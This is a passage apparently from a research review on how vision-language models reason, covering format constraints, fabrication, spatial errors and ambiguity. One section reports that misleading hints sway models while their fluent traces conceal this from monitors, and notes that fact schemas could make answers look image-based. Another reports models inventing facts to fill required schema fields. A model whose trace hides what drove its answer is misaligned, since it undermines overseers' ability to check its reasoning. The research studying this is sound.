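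The researchers built 457 such ambiguous questions from COCO, a large collection of photographs, and counted how often models gave a single answer instead of listing the possibilities or asking for clarification. The first column shows results without added instructions. In the second, the model must list the candidates before it answers. In the third, the image has visual marks. The fourth combines the marks with instructions to inspect the candidates, judge whether there is only one, and then decide. All figures are percentages.

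| Model | Default | List first | Marks only | Marks and decision steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5 | 54.7 | 98.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8 | 48.9 | 90.2 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0 | 62.0 | 95.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 |

The paper's results report a rate above 95% for the default condition, although its abstract attributes that rate to models that list the candidates correctly. Listing the candidates first lowered the rate to between 10% and 85%. Stating the facts therefore helped every model, and it helped Gemini as much as the full procedure did. The other four models often listed several candidates and still chose one.

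This is only partly a failure to use evidence, because most questions have one intended answer and a model may reasonably guess which car the user means. The decision steps may help by telling the model that it can list several answers or ask for clarification. They didn't make models ask needlessly, since all five handled at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of facts matters. The models had to identify the stage of an activity, such as whether a tool has touched an object yet or the job is finished. On physical changes, three models averaged 29.4% by default, 51.1% when they described the visible evidence, and 46.1% with a general three-step template. They scored 86.1% with instructions specific to the pair of stages that the image falls between, but 26.7% with instructions for the wrong pair.

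The correct instructions came from human labels, so they revealed part of the answer. Naming the two possible stages without further guidance raised scores by 29.3 points on physical changes but lowered them by 3.8 on traffic scenes. Adding a description of what to check raised scores by another 21 to 28 points in all four activity types tested. When the models had to pick the pair of stages themselves, the three models averaged only 47.8%. A fact schema for such questions would need a slot for the fact that decides the answer, and models are not yet good at identifying that fact.

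### Early commitment across 18 models

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured how answers develop during a trace in 18 open models, six of them trained to reason at length. As in the tests by Sinha and colleagues, the researchers stopped each trace at successive points and recorded the probability of each answer. The final answer was often already the most probable before the trace began or within its first few steps. Later steps tended to raise its probability, whether or not it was right.

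They also measured how often reasoning corrects a mistake:

net gain = share of wrong first answers corrected − share of right first answers overturned.

If a model corrects 12 of its 40 wrong first answers but overturns 6 of its 60 right ones, its net gain is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Models trained to reason had larger net gains, and on MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, their accuracy rose steadily as they were allowed more of their reasoning trace. The ordinary models improved little after the early steps. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL gained most when the text contained the full problem and least when everything was in the image. A trace can therefore influence the answer, but in these models it had the least influence when the problem depended most on visual facts.

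### Influences that the trace doesn't reveal

The same study tested whether a reader can tell from a trace what the model relied on. The researchers put entire MathVerse problems inside images and added a misleading hint as text, such as that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. They used only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. Most hints moved answers towards the wrong option, so the models followed a sentence over an image that they could read correctly.

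A second VLM then read the traces. In one test, it knew that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the model. In the other, it judged only whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. The results differed by type of model:

- **Models trained to reason** often mentioned the hint, so a reader who was looking for it could find it. But their long, fluent traces also worked it into what looked like an analysis of the image, so a reader who didn't know about the hint often missed its influence.
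- **Ordinary models** mentioned the hint less, but their short traces contained visible conflicts with the image, which gave the influence away.

In text-based tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. The two results are compatible, because a long trace contains more clues but also more material that looks like visual evidence. A fact schema could make monitoring harder, because a table listing mugs and their bounding boxes makes the answer look based on the image even if the model took it from a hint in the question.

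A model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down. In their experiment with dots, Lanham and colleagues found no sign that unwritten reasoning improved the answers, but they tested only one text-only model, in 2023. A VLM that can work out an answer without writing anything down could fill in a fact table correctly without needing the table to reach its answer.

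## What a fixed format costs

A model that fills in a fact schema has to solve the problem and follow the format at the same time, and it can record only what the fields allow. Researchers disagree about how much this lowers accuracy, and most of their tests use text rather than images.

### Three ways to impose a format

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started the dispute by comparing three methods:

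- **Format instruction.** The prompt describes the format, for example JSON with a "reason" field and an "answer" field. The model can still deviate from it.
- **Constrained decoding.** Software blocks every next token that would break a grammar, so any completed output fits it.
- **Conversion afterwards.** The model answers in ordinary prose, and a second step rewrites the answer in the required format.

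### How a grammar changes the next token

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, each allowed token w gets

P_C(w) = P(w) / Z.

Suppose a model is about to write how many red mugs are left of the plate, and the grammar accepts only digits:

| Next token | Probability without the grammar | Probability with it |
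|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "2" | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| "3" | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| "three" | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the grammar, the model gives the right number 65% of the time, as a word or a digit. With the grammar, Z is 0.40 and that rate drops to 37.5%. The grammar leaves the ratio between the probabilities of "2" and "3" unchanged, but it forbids the word that held most of the model's probability for the right answer.

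Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a result that seems to contradict this. For a fixed reasoning trace and a correct answer that the grammar allows, the answer's new probability is its old probability divided by the product of the Z values from every step. No Z exceeds 1, so the probability can't fall. In the table, the probability of "2" rises from 0.15 to 0.375. Under the proof's definition, "two" is wrong because software that expects a digit couldn't read it. So the grammar helps under strict scoring but hurts if a reader would have accepted "two". Asking for a digit in the prompt should remove most of the conflict, since it moves probability from "two" to "2" before the grammar applies.

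### The format tax

Tam and colleagues tested models that are now very old and found large losses in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text and 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, but 49.3% when the prompt specified a schema. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so parsing errors can't explain the drop. On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't influence the answer. Formats did less harm in classification, and JSON mode clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 medical diagnoses.

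*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table shows average accuracy in free-form text and the change, in percentage points, across JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Format instruction | Instruction and grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
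| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models lost accuracy on average, while the three newer closed models gained slightly from the instruction alone. For the open models, a full format instruction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the grammar lowered it by another 1.6, so better decoding software could recover only a small part of the loss. GPT-5.4 nano was an exception. It lost 59 points in mathematics under an XML grammar because it often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

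Separating reasoning from formatting helped. When the open models answered freely and then converted the answer to the fixed format, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Letting them think before producing the formatted output raised accuracy more on average, but lowered it in 11 comparisons.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, doubts that closed models are immune to losses from formatting. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same Haiku model. Differences between the schemas probably explain much of the discrepancy. Lee and colleagues' schema required reasoning and an answer, while Fan's also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, and many of Haiku's answers hit the token limit. That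 limit can't be the only cause in general, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when allowed four times as many tokens. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, or seven problems out of 133. Fan concludes that a format lowers accuracy only a little when a model has capacity to spare, and more when the task is near the model's limit.

### When constraints help

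Nguyen and colleagues tested constrained decoding on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same with and without the grammar. The table gives some of their GSM8K results, in per cent. In the last column, the model reasons freely and the grammar applies only to a short JSON answer at the end.

| Model | Reasoning in JSON, no grammar | Reasoning in JSON, grammar | Free reasoning, then grammar |
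|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.9 |

Gemma's zero comes from the scoring method. Only 0.2% of its answers parsed without the grammar, and Nguyen and colleagues count an answer that doesn't parse as wrong, even if a person could read it. Lee and colleagues try to extract the answer anyway. This difference in scoring probably explains much of their disagreement about the grammar. They agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, and in both studies models often do worse when they reason inside a format than when they reason freely.

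Some of the gains come from correcting wrong answers as well as tidying the output. In the last-letters task, one model correctly listed "o, y, a, a" and then answered "oya". With a grammar that required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". Such rules about possible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, whereas enforcing the format alone often added nothing. An image schema could use similar rules, such as requiring a count to be a whole number, but that rule would still accept a count of three when the image shows two mugs.

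### Valid output with wrong values

The risk is clearest in small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on simple reasoning tasks. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request into a calendar entry. Every output was valid with or without the grammar, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were in the duration. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it applies to exact strings. A grammar that fixes the order of fields or the spacing can block the string the model would have written,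 even if that string encodes the same entry as one the grammar allows.

Not every model lost accuracy. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under the grammar because its JSON was so poor without it. In a smaller test of four models, reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7% accuracy with all outputs valid, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema.

### From text to images

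Those five studies use text, but some of their results should carry over to images. A grammar constrains output in the same way whether the context contains words or image tokens, and valid output can still be wrong. The size of the loss may differ, because mathematics needs long working that a format can cut short, while a list of mugs is already short. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction.

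The few direct tests on images mostly concern documents. *Lot Machine* (2026) extracted entries from auction catalogues and found that enforcing the schema slightly improved most models, and that small compressed models couldn't produce valid JSON without enforcement. InternVL3.5 did slightly better without it, scoring 0.71 rather than 0.69 on structural accuracy. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best model filled in 83.0% of values correctly from text sources but 67.2% from images. Nearly all models could write valid JSON, so reading the source was evidently a bigger problem than the syntax.

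For photographs, *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a finding by Iwanowski and Gahbler (2025) that requiring structured output when a model locates objects can make it report nonexistent objects that fit the format. None of these studies has a current VLM state the same visual facts in both prose and fields, with equal prompts and equal room to reason, though that comparison matters most for fact schemas.

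### Details without a field

A schema also loses whatever it has no field for. Suppose two photographs show a mug and a plate overlapping, and differ only in which is in front. If the schema records names, colours and boxes, both photographs can produce the same table. Any system that answers only from the table must then give the same answer for both, however well it reasons, so it gets "Is the mug in front of the plate?" wrong for one of them.

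Free text can mention details nobody planned for, such as the overlap, a chipped rim or a reflection, but it also leaves details out. Details missing from the scene graph probably explain much of why LLaVA did so much worse with only the graph than with only the image in the tests by Mitra and colleagues. Adding a field for every possible detail would make the table unmanageable, and some details, such as which of 40 identical mugs a model has counted, are hard to put into words.

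A VLM that still has the image can use it to make up for a missing field, but its answer then depends on information that isn't in the table.

### Pressure to fill every field

A schema can also lead a model to invent a fact by requiring one that the input doesn't contain. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of its prose answers. It invented one every time when a JSON schema required a sentiment value, but never when the schema also allowed "insufficient evidence".

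Adding that option helped much less with other models. The nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of cases. Usman enforced a grammar that included the option on five of them, but in about 200 outputs they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction. They were able to produce it, because they used it 12 times for a less important field.

Usman blames the form for the fabrication. The evidence for this is strong for GPT-5.5 but weaker for the open models, because eight of the nine already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form.

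The type of field mattered too. For support calls without transcripts, GPT-5.5 always invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A schema for images could cause the same problem. If every mug needs a handle side and the only values are "left" and "right", the model has to guess when the handle is hidden. Usman's tests didn't include images, so we don't know how often VLMs would do this.

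### Where written reasoning breaks spatial answers

Writing facts down can hurt a model's answers even when the format isn't rigid. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) compared direct answers with answers given after short free-form reasoning in 15 open and six closed VLMs. The questions had two options, such as whether one object is in front of another. The direct answer was whichever option the model gave the higher probability immediately after the question. In the other condition, the model wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning before answering.

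On 2,850 spatial questions, reasoning significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Without one artificial set that inflated the effect, three models lost accuracy and one gained. Neutral filler text of the same length, placed in a separate turn, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, and showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The content of the reasoning therefore lowered accuracy, rather than its length or distance from the image.

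To locate the errors, Zhang examined 3,014 cases from seven models in which the direct answer was right but the reasoned answer was wrong. All the cases involved drawings of overlapping shapes.

- In 57%, the reasoning ended on a false relation, usually because the model misread the overlap.
- In 24%, the model wrote a true relation and then chose the wrong option. This happened mostly when the question reversed the wording, as when a model wrote "F is in front of K" and then had to answer "Is K behind F?"
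- In the remaining 20% or so, the model stated no clear relation.

The models' internal states often still contained the right answer. Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the true depth order from a model's internal vectors at the moment the model wrote a relation. In three models, the probe was right 88% to 93% of the time after adjusting for how common each order was, even across cases where the model had written the same claim. This doesn't show that the models could have used the information, and pushing the internal vectors in the direction the probe had found didn't improve accuracy overall.

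Once a model had written a relation, it mostly stopped using the image. Zhang mirrored 151 photographs, which swaps left and right, and measured how closely the models' answers followed the change, with 100 meaning completely. Direct answers from seven open models averaged 69.6. The average was 3.4 when each model answered about the mirrored photograph but kept the reasoning it had written for the original, without the conclusion.

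This result only appears to contradict Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that swapping a scene graph for an irrelevant one hardly mattered while the image was present. Their irrelevant graphs described other scenes, whereas Zhang's models read their own reasoning, which usually stated the relation in question. The answers from Zhang's models are causally faithful to that reasoning, so they repeat its errors.

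It follows that writing a relation helps only if the model writes it more accurately than it answers directly. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy from reasoning as

change = (W − D) + A,

where W is the accuracy of the written relation, D that of the direct answer, and A the effect of mistakes between the relation and the final answer. On photographs, A was usually close to zero, as these results for depth questions from CV-Bench suggest. All figures are percentages.

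| Model | Direct answer | Written relation | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.0 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.2 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 87.2 | 86.1 | 87.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 68.0 | 78.5 | 71.0 |

Molmo stated no depth relation in 45% of its traces, so its middle figure covers only about half of the questions. The losses don't extend to every spatial task. On a broader set of 767 questions, reasoning helped on questions about which object is higher and hurt on questions about depth, and the overall change was close to zero.

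Zhang also tried a small fact schema, a JSON object in which the models recorded the two objects, their boxes, which one was partly hidden and which was in front. On one set of drawings, this recovered 13 to 20 points of what free-form reasoning had lost in five models, although two models remained well below their direct-answer scores. On a more carefully balanced set, the "front" field was right only 50% to 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models tended to fill it using a shortcut, naming the lower shape, which is often closer in real photographs.

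The closed models did better. Reasoning didn't significantly reduce their ability to judge depth, even on a harder set of drawings. When Zhang swapped the image after the models had written their reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed what they had written. Zhang had turned off hidden reasoning for the last three, so the difference may come from that setting rather than the models. Checking the image again doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, either. In the 17 cases where Claude's written relation was false for the original image, it usually kept the wrong answer with that image still in view.

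Training may help open models. In a pilot, Zhang fine-tuned one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to choose the answer that matched the image when given reasoning that was sometimes wrong. Before training, reasoning lowered the model's score on the main pool by 3.0 points. After training, it lowered the score by 0.1.

### Design choices

These results favour a small schema with optional fields. Forcing an assertion after every step lowered accuracy in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, and Usman's results also count against required fields. Leaving a field out is ambiguous, though, because the model may have overlooked it. An explicit value distinguishes the two cases:

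```
{"name": "mug", "colour": "red", "handle_side": "not_visible"}
```

Every field with a fixed list of values needs a "not visible" option. A model that always chose it would be no more useful than one that always guessed, so developers should also test whether their model uses the option correctly, both on images where the detail is hidden and on images where it is clear.

For questions that need several steps, the evidence supports letting the model reason freely from a few checked facts. The model can put the count and position of the mugs into fields, reason about them in prose, and convert the answer to the required format at the end. If everything has to go into one JSON object, the reasoning field should come before the answer. Checking the facts matters more than putting them in fields. Zhang replaced each model's first sentence about which shape was in front with the true relation,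 whether or not the model had got it right, and let the model continue. Five of the six models then scored 14 to 35 points higher than when they answered directly. The true relations came from the known layout of the drawings, whereas a real checker would sometimes be wrong.

For simple perception, such as which of two objects is closer, a direct answer is often the better choice with open models. On the drawings Zhang tested, the JSON schema didn't beat direct answers on average, and none of the run-time methods Zhang tried on new questions reliably beat them. But a direct answer leaves no stated facts to check, and it is hard to know in advance which questions are simple enough to answer directly. Zhang tried using the model's confidence in its direct answer to decide when to reason, but the gains on the original questions didn't carry over reliably to new ones.
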